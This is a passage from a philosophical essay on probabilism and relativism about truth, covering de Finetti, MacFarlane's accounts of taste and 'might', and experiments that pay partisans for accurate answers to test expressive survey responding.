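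De Finetti had a mathematical example of the same confusion. Mathematicians once argued over whether the endless sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 1/2, but the answer depends only on which sense of "sum" they meant. In the ordinary sense it has no sum, because its running total keeps alternating between 1 and 0. In a sense due to Ernesto Cesàro, which uses the average of the running totals, its sum is 1/2.

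The dispute about the thermometer is different. If the patient says that it is broken, he and the physician mean the same thing by "38.0 °C" but disagree about his body. Further measurements, rather than a dictionary, can help them. Doubts about facts and doubts about words can also occur together. If Polymarket's traders had seen only a blurred picture of Zelensky, they might have wondered both what he was wearing and what to call it.

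The voters' decision determined who received the money, but not whether the outfit was a suit. It didn't even determine whether there had been a consensus of credible reporting, since the voters could have been wrong about that. If "Zelensky wore a suit" is true in one sense and false in another, it expresses two propositions, and those who bet "yes" and those who bet "no" can agree about both.

### Claims that no bet can settle

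Some factual claims cannot be tested conclusively, even by people who agree on what every word means. A single white raven would refute the claim that all ravens are black, but no number of black ones would prove it. If the physician bought a ticket that paid £1 only once someone had proved the claim, it might never pay out.

Berkovitz says that de Finetti gave probabilities only to verifiable events. If nobody can settle a bet, nobody loses money on it, so there is no sure loss to distinguish coherent credences from incoherent ones. But a strict version of this rule would exclude too much. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 that all ravens are black and 0.5 that the next raven is black. She has made a mistake, because if all ravens are black, the next one is. A probabilist who won't assign a probability to the general claim can't explain what is wrong with her credences.

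De Finetti asked only for a conceivable observation, but it is not obvious what counts as conceivable. Elliot describes how Peirce defined the probability of heads by an endless series of tosses, and defended this by imagining that each interval between tosses was half as long as the one before. If the first interval is 30 seconds, all the tosses are over in a minute. By that standard, inspecting an endless supply of ravens is also conceivable. But de Finetti wanted procedures that people could carry out, at least roughly. He could still use a general law to guide his bets on the next hundred ravens, and those bets can be settled.

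The distant past creates a different problem. Suppes, in *Some Philosophical Reflections on de Finetti's Thought*, quotes Vailati's view that even a belief about the past refers to the future as an essential part of its meaning. If the physician believes that the patient reached 38.0 °C last Tuesday, she expects to find the number on his chart. But if the chart burns and, a century later, nobody remembers the patient, nobody has anything left to expect, yet the claim that he reached 38.0 °C seems to mean exactly what it meant before.

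An antirealist can say that a nurse with a thermometer would have seen 38.2 on Tuesday. Douven and colleagues use the same idea in their definition of truth, and Williamson raised two awkward cases for it. Mary isn't blushing, but she would blush if we looked at her. And someone being blown up by a bomb isn't in a good position to judge whether that is happening. Douven and colleagues reply that we could observe Mary without her seeing us, and that the definition might require certainty from most people instead of everyone. More fundamentally, they think an antirealist should reject the worry that a claim's truth could differ from what well-placed observers would find. A realist can explain the nurse's reading by saying that the patient's temperature was 38.2 °C, but an antirealist has to accept that she would have seen 38.2 without this explanation.

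Unobservable things are often easier to bet on than the forgotten past, because theories about them have observable consequences. Elliot reports that Vailati and Calderoni counted this as indirect verification. They thought it useless to argue about two theories only if all their observable consequences were the same.

There may be real cases of this kind. Two theories can describe a billiard ball that moves without friction on a table with a rounded obstacle in the middle. In one, the ball follows the exact laws of mechanics. In the other, it stays for a while in one small region of the table and then jumps to one of two points, as if somebody had tossed a coin. According to a theorem by Donald Ornstein and Benjamin Weiss, which Suppes explains, some physical processes fit both kinds of theory equally well, however many observations we make, if our measurements have a fixed limit of accuracy.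 A better instrument might rule out one random theory, but somebody could then construct another for the new limit. Suppes thinks the result would have pleased de Finetti, who regarded the choice between determinism and indeterminism as undecidable and illusory.

A realist says that the ball either jumps or doesn't, even if we never learn which. De Finetti's view is attractive here because the two theories give us the same expectations about everything we can measure. But this doesn't support relativism, because nobody has any reason to say that the ball jumps for the physician and rolls smoothly for the patient.

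### Whether truth depends on testing

These cases suggest an objection to the whole probabilist reply. If probabilists explain truth by what would settle a bet, they seem to make truth depend on whether people can test a claim. This is a serious objection to anyone who defines truth that way. The logician Frederic Fitch found a short argument from the premise that every truth can be known to the conclusion that every truth is known. Suppose the patient's temperature was 37.43 °C at 11.17 and nobody ever finds out. Then it is true that his temperature was 37.43 °C and that nobody ever knows this. But nobody could know that whole claim, because knowing the first part would make the second part false. So if there is an unknown truth, there is also a truth that can't be known.

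Douven and colleagues avoid the result because their definition doesn't imply that every truth can be known. For example, every inquirer's credence in a theoretical truth may approach 1 without ever reaching it. The result may be harder to avoid for other theories that tie truth to testing.

Probabilists don't need any such definition. They can use bets as evidence that believing a claim doesn't make it true, just as they use bets as evidence of a person's credences. When the physician loses her bet because the patient's temperature stays below 38.0 °C, her loss shows that her confidence did not raise it. Her confidence presumably has no more influence over his temperature on nights when nobody records it.

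This is an inference from claims people can test to similar claims they can't, so it is weaker than a lost bet. A relativist could accept everything that bets show and hold that only untestable claims are true for one person and false for another, and she would never lose money by it. But she would have to say that when a fire destroys the chart, a temperature that had been the same for everyone becomes 38.2 °C for the physician and 37.6 °C for the patient.

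## Relativism confined to taste and to what is probable

The most fully developed local relativism covers claims about what is tasty and what is likely, and leaves the patient's temperature alone.

### Poisonous tomatoes and delicious tomatoes

*How to Be a Relativist About Truth* (MacFarlane 2004) begins with two disagreements. Sam says that tomatoes are poisonous and that they are delicious, and Sal denies both claims. The claims have the same grammar, but people treat the disputes differently. Everyone agrees that there is a fact about whether tomatoes are poisonous and that either Sam or Sal is wrong about it. People hesitate to call anyone wrong about whether they are delicious, and few would suggest an investigation.

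The idea that deliciousness is as objective as poison, and that many of us are bad at detecting it, fits poorly with how people talk. As MacFarlane points out, people who have tried a food call it tasty if they like its flavour and not tasty if they don't. It would be bizarre for someone who can't stand durian to wonder whether it might still be tasty. If tastiness were objective, this habit would be a very unreliable way to detect it, and anyone who kept to it would have to believe that their own palate was better than other people's. We are less stubborn about saltiness, and someone who finds a soup salty when nobody else at the table does will begin to doubt her own sense of taste.

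Contextualists about taste think "delicious" means something like "delicious to me". On this view the word works like "local", which picks out different bars when people use it in different cities. This explains why Sam needs to consult only his own palate. But if he has said only that tomatoes taste good to him, Sal has no more reason to answer "No, they aren't" than to answer "No, you don't" if he said he liked them.

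The contextualist could reply that "delicious" means delicious to everyone in the conversation. Sal's answer then makes sense, but Sam should withdraw his claim as soon as he hears that she dislikes tomatoes, and people don't do that. Agreement is a problem too. Suppose Sam and Sal both like raisins, and each thinks the other doesn't. They agree that raisins are tasty, but not that raisins are tasty to Sam, to Sal or to both of them.

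An expressivist about taste says that "That's delicious" expresses the speaker's liking for something and is neither true nor false. But someone who says "If the tomatoes are delicious, Bobby will want some" hasn't expressed a liking for anything, so the expressivist has to explain what "delicious" contributes to that sentence.

### How the truth of "delicious" depends on who is assessing it

MacFarlane's own account works as follows.

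1. "The tomato is delicious" expresses the same proposition whoever says it. Sam asserts this proposition and Sal denies it.
2. The proposition is true or false only relative to a world and a standard of taste. The world determines what flavour the tomato has, and the standard determines whether that flavour is good. A standard in this sense is a person's pattern of likes and dislikes, and he need not be able to describe it.
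3. The relevant flavour is the one the food had when the speaker made the claim. If someone praises a plate of pasta at noon, and by three o'clock it has hardened in the sun and attracted flies, she has nothing to take back.
4. The relevant standard belongs to whoever is assessing the claim. Sam's claim is true as he assesses it and false as Sal assesses it.
5. A speaker may assert what is true by her own present standard. If her taste changes so that an earlier assertion is no longer true by her standard, she must take it back.

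The fourth step makes this a relativism about truth. MacFarlane (2005), in *Making Sense of Relative Truth*, uses the claim that Helen was beautiful at the beginning of the Trojan War to show that adding a standard to the theory would not be enough. An absolutist could accept that the claim is true relative to an aesthetic standard but hold that only one standard counts. A contextualist could say that the speaker's standard counts. In both cases, everyone who assesses a particular speaker's claim should reach the same verdict. The verdict varies between assessors only if the assessor supplies the standard, as in the radical reading of Protagoras's wind.

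MacFarlane concedes that the choice between the speaker's standard and the assessor's makes no practical difference to which assertions a speaker may make. When Sam speaks he is also the assessor, so both theories give him the same permission. They differ over whether he must later retract what he said. Joey loves fish sticks at ten and says that they are tasty, but by twenty he no longer likes them. If the speaker's standard counts, his childhood assertion was accurate and can stand. On the relativist account he must retract it, though he did nothing wrong in making it. Blameless retraction also happens in ordinary cases. Someone may say on good evidence that Uncle Jack is coming to lunch, and retract it when Aunt Sally telephones to say that he has broken his leg.

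The evidence for a duty to retract is mostly MacFarlane's sense of what speakers would naturally say, and not everyone will share it. An adult whose mother reminds him that he praised fish sticks as a child might easily answer that he used to like them, without retracting the praise.

MacFarlane's relativism is mainly a theory of what people must take back, so it doesn't compete with the probabilist's theory of credences. Because a belief is a state, a person who gives one up has no earlier act to undo. MacFarlane illustrates this with two men walking in an Italian garden who both admire a woman called Viola. Alberto keeps planting flags that declare her the loveliest woman on earth, while Bernardo carries a single flag with the same words. When they both fall for Cynthia, Alberto has to go back and pull up his flags, but Bernardo only has to repaint his. MacFarlane concludes that if people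 had beliefs but never asserted anything, there would be no theoretical need for relative truth.

### Can people disagree if nobody is at fault?

Kölbel defines a faultless disagreement as one in which one person believes a proposition, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. He thinks disputes about taste are like this. One objection is Rovane's point that two people who are both right aren't really disagreeing. The logician Gottlob Frege argued that if something were true only for the person who believed it, different people's opinions could never contradict each other.

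MacFarlane replies that "fault" and "disagreement" each have several meanings, and that the objection succeeds on some of them. Sam can't coherently say "I disagree with you, but what you believe is true." If a fault is a false belief, there are no faultless disagreements. But a fault might be breaking the rules for forming beliefs. Kölbel seems to mean this, because he says it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true in one's own perspective. Sam and Sal both follow that rule, since each believes what is true by his or her own standard. They still disagree, because nobody who assesses their beliefs can call both accurate.

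The main accounts of "delicious" differ in how much disagreement they find between Sam and Sal.

| Account | How Sam and Sal disagree |
|---|---|
| "Delicious" means "delicious to me", or only expresses a liking | Neither could adopt the other's attitude to tomatoes without giving up their own |
| They believe and deny one proposition, and each believer's standard counts | Neither could adopt the other's belief without giving up their own, but both beliefs can be accurate |
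| They believe and deny one proposition, and the assessor's standard counts | No assessor can call both beliefs accurate, but each belief is accurate as its owner assesses it |
| Deliciousness is objective | At least one belief is inaccurate, even as its owner assesses it |

People can also disagree in their credences. In one of MacFarlane's examples, one weather reporter has a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and another has 0.8. Both expect rain, but neither could adopt the other's credence without changing his mind. The patient's credence of 0.2 and the physician's of 0.7 conflict in the same way, and neither is a false belief.

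This is a good answer to the charge of incoherence, but it leaves disputes about taste weaker than disputes about fact. Sal can show Sam a medical textbook to prove that tomatoes aren't poisonous, but to make him take back his claim that they're delicious, she would have to get him to dislike them. MacFarlane accepts this and advises against the phrase "faultless disagreement" because it is easy to misunderstand.

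### A bet on a tomato

"Sam will enjoy the tomato" is an empirical claim, even though it is about someone's taste. Two people can bet on it and settle the bet by giving Sam the tomato and watching his face. If they suspect he might fake his reaction to help a friend win, they can keep the bet secret from him.

Now suppose Sam pays Sal £0.50 for a ticket that pays £1 if the tomato is delicious. They cut it in half and eat it. He likes it and she doesn't. By his standard she owes him £1, and by hers she owes him nothing. They both know what the tomato tastes like and who enjoyed it, so they have nothing left to find out. If they ask the nurse to decide, she can only judge by her own taste. Relativism about "delicious" gives them no way to settle the bet, because on that view each of them is assessing the claim correctly. The duty to retract would make matters worse, because if Sal came to like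 that flavour next summer, she would have to take back her denial, and Sam could ask for his £1.

The traders who bet on Zelensky's suit also had all the facts they needed, but they disagreed about what "suit" covered. If MacFarlane is right, Sam and Sal mean the same thing by "delicious". Both problems have a similar remedy, which is a better contract. Sam and Sal can name a taster, such as Sam himself, the hospital cook, or a majority of the ten patients on the ward. The question of whether seven of the ten patients enjoyed the tomato has the same answer for everybody, including people who hate tomatoes. But then the bet is no longer on the claim that Sam and Sal were arguing about, so Sal could lose it and still say that the tomato wasn't delicious.

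### An untried dish

Suppose the patient has never eaten the hospital's fish pie, and his credence that it is delicious is 0.6. On MacFarlane's account, the natural answer is that he is uncertain about the pie's flavour. He assesses the claim by his own taste, so he is 60 per cent confident that the pie has a flavour he likes. That is an ordinary credence, and he can test it by tasting the pie. His Brier score will be 0.16 if he likes it and 0.36 if he doesn't.

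The forkful has to show him how the pie really tastes, which it won't if he has a heavy cold or has just brushed his teeth. His credence also isn't quite a forecast of his future enjoyment. MacFarlane describes someone who has eaten only supermarket apples and signs up for a four-week tasting course that he expects to change his taste completely. If the teacher hands him four apples on the first day and asks which is the tastiest, he will answer at once. He can be sure that one of them is delicious while doubting that he will enjoy it in a month.

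It is odd to call a food tasty without having tried it. Even if a trusted critic writes that fried rattlesnake tastes just like fried chicken, someone who loves fried chicken wouldn't normally say that rattlesnake is tasty. They could still have a credence of 0.9 that it is tasty, and order it.

Suppose the physician has a credence of 0.3 that the fish pie is delicious. They both try it, and he likes it but she doesn't. If we score each of them by their own taste, he gets 0.16 and she gets 0.09, so both have done fairly well. They can't both do well on whether he will reach 38.0 °C, because with credences of 0.7 and 0.2, one of them must score 0.49 or worse. Shared evidence can also move their credences about the pie in opposite directions. If the cook tells them that it is full of dill, which he loves and she hates, his credence should rise and hers should fall.

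### "He might have a fever"

Claims about what is possible or probable are a harder case, because they seem to describe the world rather than anyone's taste. In an example of MacFarlane's, Sally hasn't seen Joe all day and says he might be in China. George replies that Joe can't be in China, because he doesn't have his visa yet. Sally admits she was wrong.

If "might" meant "for all I know", Sally would have no mistake to admit, since Joe's being in China was compatible with what she knew. "For all George and I know" is too narrow as well, because a stranger who overheard them in the coffee queue and knew about the visa could also have corrected her, as could someone who listened to a recording a year later. But if her claim covered what all these people know, she had no right to make it.

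"Probably" raises the same difficulty. The philosopher Huw Price imagines a surgeon who tells a patient that the operation has probably succeeded, and that they could find out for sure, but the tests are painful. The surgeon can't be talking about all the evidence anyone could get, because he admits he doesn't have it all. But he doesn't seem to be talking only about his own evidence. A colleague with more evidence could say that the operation has probably failed, and she would be contradicting him even if she agreed about what his evidence supported.

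MacFarlane solves this by letting the assessor supply the information, just as the assessor supplies the standard for "delicious". Sally is entitled to say that Joe might be in China, because nothing she knows rules it out. George is entitled to reject her claim because of what he knows. Once Sally hears about the visa, her claim is false by her own information too, and she has to take it back.

The philosopher Richard Dietz raised a problem about assessors who know less than the original speaker. Suppose a mathematician proves a theorem and says that it must be true, but by the next day she has forgotten whether she proved it. Her information now leaves open that the theorem is false, so it seems she should call yesterday's statement false, which is absurd. MacFarlane replies that the assessor's situation determines which information counts, and that this can be the original speaker's information.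 His reply handles the mathematician's case, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can explain many awkward verdicts by choosing a different body of information.

Speakers sometimes refuse to retract a claim about what might be so. Kai von Fintel and Anthony Gillies imagine that Alex tells Billy the keys might be in the drawer. Billy looks, finds nothing and complains. Alex protests that she never said they were there, only that they might be. MacFarlane thinks Alex is arguing that her remark was reasonable, which is different from standing by it. He also allows that she may have meant only that, for all she knew, the keys were in the drawer.

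### Expressing a credence

The main rival treatment is closer to probabilism. Price thinks that "probably" shows how a speaker is putting a claim forward and isn't part of what she asserts. On a simple version of this view, a physician who says "He will probably reach 38.0 °C" expresses a credence above 0.5. She hasn't asserted a proposition about probability, so we don't have to ask whose information would make it true. De Finetti compared odd probabilities with odd tastes, and on this view the comparison is partly apt, because both reveal a person's state of mind. But her credence can be scored against the thermometer reading, while her liking for broth has nothing similar to be scored against.

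The rival view also seems to give a better account of numerical forecasts. Suppose a forecaster says that there is a 70 per cent chance of rain tonight, and it stays dry. By morning everyone's information rules out rain, so on MacFarlane's account she should apparently take her forecast back. Most people would say instead that something with a 30 per cent chance happened. MacFarlane could reply, as he does for Alex, that the forecaster meant only to report what her evidence supported at the time.

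Longer sentences are the rival's weak point, as they were for expressivism about taste. Someone who says "If it might be raining, we should take umbrellas" need not be expressing any credence in rain. MacFarlane gives an argument that shows how much there is to explain:

- If it is raining, the streets can't be dry.
- The streets might be dry.
- Therefore, it isn't raining.

Niko has sat in his office all day with the blinds closed. He can accept the premises "If it is raining, the streets can't be dry" and "The streets might be dry", but he can't conclude from them that it isn't raining. That conclusion does follow if we drop "can't" and "might" and say that the streets are not dry if it is raining, and that they are dry. An account of what people express when they say only "The streets might be dry" doesn't explain this difference.

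Seth Yalcin has developed a version of the rival view with systematic rules for such sentences. He thinks that to believe it might be raining is just to consider whether it is raining without believing that it isn't. MacFarlane thinks it is to believe a further proposition, so someone could, irrationally, believe both that it isn't raining and that it might be. On Yalcin's view, nobody could believe both. The patient and the physician can place the same bets whether Yalcin or MacFarlane is right.

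### Truth for credences

Some philosophers want credences to be true as well as accurate. In 2018 Sarah Moss argued that a credence can amount to knowledge, which would require the credence to be true. Schimmelpfennig (2023), in *Probabilistic Truth, Relativism, and Objective Chance*, asks what could make it true. Suppose Thilo has one of 1,000 tickets in a lottery with a single winner. The draw is over, but he hasn't heard the result, and he believes his ticket has probably lost. He seems to know this, although the ticket has already either won or lost.

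A relativist could say that "Thilo's ticket has probably lost" is true for anyone whose evidence makes a loss more probable than not. It would then be true for Thilo and false for someone who had read that he won. Schimmelpfennig objects that this does not properly allow for misleading evidence. In Schimmelpfennig's example, a letter from the town council tells a woman called Alice that officials have entered her in a lottery and drawn a ball for her from an urn with 999 losing balls and one winning one. She concludes that she has probably lost. The letter is a lie. The officials planned a pleasant surprise and filled the urn with 999 winning balls and one losing one, but some angry secretaries secretly reversed the numbers for a few draws, including hers.

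Alice's belief was right by luck, so it doesn't seem to be knowledge. We want to say that the letter could easily have misled her. But if the truth of her belief depended only on what her own evidence made probable, the letter could not have misled her about it, even if nobody had tampered with the urn. If we judged by our evidence instead, and knew that Thilo had won, we would have to say that the correct odds had misled him, which is odd.

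Schimmelpfennig proposes that the truth of such beliefs depends on objective chances, which are probabilities that belong to events themselves and can change over time. The assessor's evidence determines only which time counts. The proposal relies on David Lewis's principle that a person's credence should match the chance at a given time, provided her evidence bears on the outcome only through the chances at that time. The relevant time is the earliest one for which the assessor's evidence meets this condition.

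For someone who knows only the rules of Thilo's lottery, that moment is just before the draw. His chance of losing was then 0.999, so for this person it is true that he has probably lost. For someone who has read a correct report that he won, the moment is after the draw, when the chance that he had lost was 0, so for this person it is false that he has probably lost. If nobody had tampered with Alice's urn, her chance of losing would have been 0.001 whatever the letter contained, and the letter would have misled her.

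This theory allows less relativity than one that relies on evidence alone. Suppose some criminals in Paris have misleading evidence that James Bond is in Paris, and one says that he is unlikely to be in London. Spies in London overhear this and know better. If everyone's evidence picks out the same moment, and the chance that Bond was in London was high at that moment, then the criminal's claim is false for the criminals too.

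The proposal is only as clear as the idea of objective chance, which Schimmelpfennig doesn't analyze. De Finetti would have rejected it, since he denied that there is a true probability for a credence to match. Suppose, though, that the patient's evidence and the physician's both pick out nine o'clock, when the patient's chance of reaching 38.0 °C was 0.6. "He will probably reach 38.0 °C" would be true for both of them, and neither a credence of 0.2 nor one of 0.7 would be exactly right. The midnight reading couldn't reveal the chance, because 0.6 is compatible with either result, but they can settle their bet and work out their Brier scores without knowing it.

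### Why the temperature is different

These theories all rely on facts that are not relative. The tomato has a flavour, Joe is in some country, and Thilo's ticket has won or lost. A relativist about the patient's temperature would still need something in the assessor that plays the role the palate plays for taste.

The assessor's information is not a good candidate, even though the patient and the physician know different things, because it affects the two kinds of claim differently. Suppose at ten past midnight the physician is asleep in the next room, and the nurse has just read the printed record, which gives 37.6 °C as the highest temperature of the night. On MacFarlane's account, "He might have reached 38.0 °C" is true relative to what the physician knows and false relative to what the nurse knows. "He reached 38.0 °C" is false for both of them, although the physician doesn't know it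 yet.

People also respond differently to disagreements about taste and about readings. MacFarlane's case for relative truth begins with the fact that we go on calling a food tasty when others dislike it, and see no reason to check. But if the patient reads 37.6 on the display and the physician reads 38.2, both will look again.

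## Do people who profess different truths expect different things?

In 1988, at the end of Ronald Reagan's presidency, interviewers asked Americans whether unemployment had got better or worse since 1980. The rate had fallen from 7.1 to 5.5 per cent. More than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said it had got better, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna 2015) cites these figures as an example of what many political scientists had taken for a difference in perception. A Democrat lost nothing by answering wrongly, and she may have heard the question as an invitation to say what she thought of Reagan, so the parties may not have had separate truths about unemployment, even though their answers make it seem so.

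A probabilist would test this by paying people for correct answers. If Democrats and Republicans really believe different things, their answers should stay about as far apart when they are paid, because each side will try to earn the money by saying what it believes. If their answers are partly displays of loyalty, payment should bring the answers closer together.

Neither result would decide whether truth is relative. If the gap closes, a relativist can say that the two sides had the same truth all along and only talked as if they didn't. If it stays open, a probabilist can attribute it to different evidence and priors. The experiments test how far people's professed beliefs match what they expect, which both relativists and probabilists should want to know before they use a political dispute as an example.

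### Paying for correct answers

Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2013), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, worked out what payment should do before they tried it. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, one flattering to Democrats and the other to Republicans. A Democrat has a credence of *p* in the flattering answer and gets a pleasure of *c* from giving it. She also values honesty, in proportion to how probable she thinks her answer is, and a correct answer earns her a payment of *I*. The flattering answer is then worth (1 + *I*)*p* + *c* to her, and the other is worth (1 + *I*)(1 − *p*). She gives the flattering one if

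*c* ≥ (1 + *I*)(1 − 2*p*).

If her credence in it is 0.3 and nobody pays her, a pleasure of 0.4 is enough to make her give it. With a payment of 1, she needs a pleasure of 0.8. A Democrat whose pleasure is 0.6 will therefore give the answer that flatters her party when she isn't paid, and the answer she thinks is correct when she is. But if her credence is 0.5, the right-hand side is zero however large the payment. She has no idea which answer is correct, so any pleasure is enough to make her give the flattering one. For this reason, Bullock and colleagues also paid some people to admit that they didn't know.

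Their first experiment, in October 2008, included 419 Democrats and Republicans from an internet survey. Everyone had 20 seconds for each question. For every correct answer, about half the participants received an entry in a draw for a $200 gift certificate, which made a correct answer worth about 17 cents. The researchers scored answers from 0 for the most Republican to 1 for the most Democratic. On the questions that divided the parties, the average gap was 0.118 without payment and 0.053 with it, a fall of 55 per cent.

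The second experiment, in 2012, used 795 Democrats and Republicans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. The partisan gap was 0.145 among people who received a flat fee and 0.058 among those who earned between 10 cents and a dollar for each correct answer. A third group was also paid for correct answers but could choose "don't know" for between a fifth and a third of that payment. Its gap was 0.028, 80 per cent smaller than with a flat fee.

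In the third group, people could take a fifth of the prize for saying "don't know", and they did so for 48 per cent of their answers. The offer works rather like a betting price. People otherwise answered by placing a slider that covered a fifth of the scale, so a random guess had about one chance in five of being right. Someone who takes the offer can hardly think that any position on the scale is much more likely than the others. These people had been giving partisan answers to questions on which they had almost no expectations.

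In *Expressive Survey Responding*, the main critique of this research, Malka and Adelman (2022) object to how Bullock and colleagues counted those answers. Bullock and colleagues placed every "don't know" at the same point on the scale for both parties, which removes any gap between the people who chose it. Someone who leans slightly towards her party's answer, and would have given it as an honest guess, is then counted as having no leaning. The results fit this objection. If 48 per cent of each party answer "don't know" and the rest keep a gap of 0.058, the overall gap will be 0.030, almost exactly what the experiment found. The second payment seems to have led uncertain people to answer "don't know" without bringing anyone else's estimates closer together.

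Prior and colleagues got similar results from nationally representative samples in 2004 and 2008. They asked about matters such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt, and offered some people $1 or $2 for each correct answer. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that erred in favour of a person's own party minus the percentage that erred against it. Payment reduced this bias from 11.5 points to 6.1. In the 2008 survey, they also asked some people to answer as accurately as possible, which reduced bias about as much as payment did. The bias was 3.4 points with the request, 3.8 with payment and 9.9 with neither.

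Prior and colleagues called their findings "bad news for survey research, but good news for democracy". But when the questions mentioned President Bush, the effect of money and requests fell by about half, and what remained could have been due to chance. Reminding people that the questions concerned Bush's record may have been enough to make them answer out of loyalty again.

Four preregistered experiments on political headlines had similar results. The 3,364 American participants judged whether headlines were accurate, and some could earn up to a dollar for correct answers. Payment reduced the partisan gap by about 30 per cent, mainly because people accepted more true headlines that suited the other party. In the first experiment, the share of these headlines they accepted rose from 38 to 52 per cent. Payment had no clear effect on belief in false headlines. When the researchers instead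 paid participants to pick out headlines that their own party would like, the participants became worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

### Forecasts of inflation

In *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, Rholes and Wabitsch (2026) report one of the largest effects. They collected 2,017 responses from Americans asked to forecast inflation over the coming year, in September 2024, before the presidential election, and again in March 2025, after Donald Trump had taken office. A year later, some respondents were due a fixed $4, while others were due up to $10 based on the accuracy of their forecasts.

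Rholes and Wabitsch measured the gap between the parties as the average distance the Democrats' forecasts would have to move for their distribution to match the Republicans'. Before the election, the gap was 8.6 percentage points with a fixed fee and 2.2 with payment for accuracy. After the election, it was 18.2 and 6.1. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap by 75 per cent in the first survey and 66 per cent in the second, or roughly 70 per cent overall.

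The median forecasts moved much less. After the election, the median without payment for accuracy was 5.0 per cent among Democrats and 1.8 per cent among Republicans. With payment, the medians were 4.0 and 2.0, so the gap between them shrank by less than 40 per cent. The Democrats' mean, which is sensitive to extreme answers, fell from 14.9 to 6.3. Much of the 70 per cent therefore came from extreme forecasts becoming rarer or less extreme. Someone who forecasts inflation of 50 per cent may be protesting against the president, but she may also be careless or have misunderstood the question, and payment discourages carelessness as well as protest.

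Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the gap to cheap talk, meaning answers that people give because being wrong has no consequences for them. Republicans gave the higher forecasts under Joe Biden and Democrats did under Trump, which fits an explanation based on party loyalty. But a Democrat could also sincerely expect a new president's policies to raise prices, and the remaining gap between the medians suggests that some did.

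These reductions are among the largest on record. Across 44 American studies that used payments, requests for honesty and other methods, the average difference between the parties fell by about a quarter, from about 19 per cent of the scale to 14 per cent. The parties also agreed more than the word "polarisation" suggests. Even before these methods were applied, the average Democrat's and average Republican's answers tended to rise and fall together from question to question, with a correlation of 0.81.

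### Thinking harder, or guessing the answer key

Payment could close a gap between partisans' answers even if their unpaid answers were sincere. Prior and colleagues point out that people rarely have a figure for unemployment in memory. They put an answer together on the spot, and someone with no reason to make an effort may stop as soon as she remembers something that suits her party. If she is offered $2, she may keep thinking and remember that her sister found a job easily. On this account, her first answer was hasty but sincere, and payment changed the belief it was supposed to reveal.

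Malka and Adelman describe an experiment in which Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration in 2009 and Trump's in 2017, and asked which crowd was larger. Obama's obviously was, yet 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the other photograph, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters and 3 per cent of people who hadn't voted. The question took little thought, and it is hard to believe that these Trump voters saw a different picture. But most Trump voters gave the correct answer without being paid, which suggests a limit to how many people will say something plainly false out of loyalty.

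Khanna and Sood (2017), in *Motivated Responding in Studies of Factual Learning*, tried to separate what people learn from what they report. They showed people an invented study of whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns affects crime. One version had these results:

| | Crime rose | Crime fell |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 |

Crime fell in 25 per cent of the cities with a ban and in only 16 per cent of the others, so the data favour the ban. A hasty reader who notices the 223 concludes instead that bans go with rising crime. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, which reverses the correct conclusion. Khanna and Sood then took the table away and asked what it had shown. They offered some people an extra 10 cents for the correct answer only at this point, so the money could not have made anyone read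 the table more carefully.

Without payment, people who opposed carrying concealed weapons were 14 points more likely to answer correctly when the data supported their view. Payment removed this advantage. Among people who supported carrying them, the advantage was 12 points without payment and 14 with it. A third, more representative sample, which saw only unwelcome results, showed the same contrast. Payment raised correct answers from 26 to 33 per cent among opponents, while supporters stayed at about a third. Some opponents had apparently understood a result that they didn't want to report, while supporters seem to have misread the table in their own favour. The experiments don't show why the two groups differed, and 10 cents might still have made some people think harder about what they remembered.

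The chance to earn money by reporting an unwelcome result also made people more inclined to doubt the study behind it. Khanna and Sood call this the "whack-a-mole nature" of bias. The sickroom equivalent would be a patient who admits that the display shows 38.2 and then decides that the thermometer is faulty.

People may instead say whatever they expect the researcher to mark as correct. Fact-checkers judged the headlines, and someone who thinks fact-checkers are biased can still earn a dollar by predicting their verdicts. She is then betting on how the claim will be judged rather than on whether it is true, as a trader might have bet on how Polymarket's voters would describe Zelensky's jacket. This probably isn't the whole explanation. In the fourth headline experiment, some people received no money but read a short text about the value of accuracy and a promise of feedback on their answers.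 They also accepted more true headlines from the other side, and the effect was about 63 per cent as large as that of payment.

If people had been hiding what they knew, paying them should also have made their answers more accurate. In the surveys by Prior and colleagues, payment modestly raised the share of correct answers, from 32 to 36 per cent. Malka and Adelman note that payment didn't improve accuracy in the experiments by Bullock and colleagues, although the gap between the parties shrank. Many of those participants probably didn't know the correct answers, which fits their readiness to take money for saying "don't know".

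### Claims that people will bet on

Malka and Adelman mainly object that the early experiments avoided the questions people fight about. Few voters have strong feelings about exactly how much the government spends on interest, and the gaps that payment closed were already small. They cite experiments by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar on more divisive questions, such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Most gaps there were between 30 and 50 points, and payment reduced them by about a third. On questions about Covid-19, where the largest gap was 50 points, payment made no difference.

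In April 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues asked Americans to predict the number of confirmed Covid cases that month. Democrats predicted more than Republicans did, and paying people for accuracy didn't narrow the gap. Mobile phone location data showed that people in Republican-voting counties also kept less distance from others. In this case, Democrats and Republicans seem to have expected different things and acted accordingly.

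The best test of a deeply political belief concerns Trump's false claim that fraud cost him the 2020 election. Journalists and scholars wondered whether the many Republicans who endorsed it meant what they said. *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie* (Graham and Yair 2022) tested this in several ways, including a list experiment. In a list experiment, people say only how many statements on a list they agree with, and some lists include an extra statement, here one about fraud. The difference between the average counts gives the share of people who accept the extra statement, without anyone having to admit to it. The list experiment put the share of Republicans who believed that Biden won only because of fraud at 53 per cent, and 55 per cent of other Republicans agreed when asked directly.

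They also let people bet on their beliefs. A bet on whether there had been fraud would have needed a judge both sides trusted, so they used predictions that Trump's supporters were making at the time. In late November 2020, they asked 932 Republicans who would be president on 21 January 2021, and 26.6 per cent said Trump. The same people then chose between two tickets for a $100 draw, one that could win only if Trump was president on that day and the other only if Biden was. This time 20.9 per cent chose the Trump ticket, so about a fifth of those who had predicted that he would stay in office were apparently not serious.

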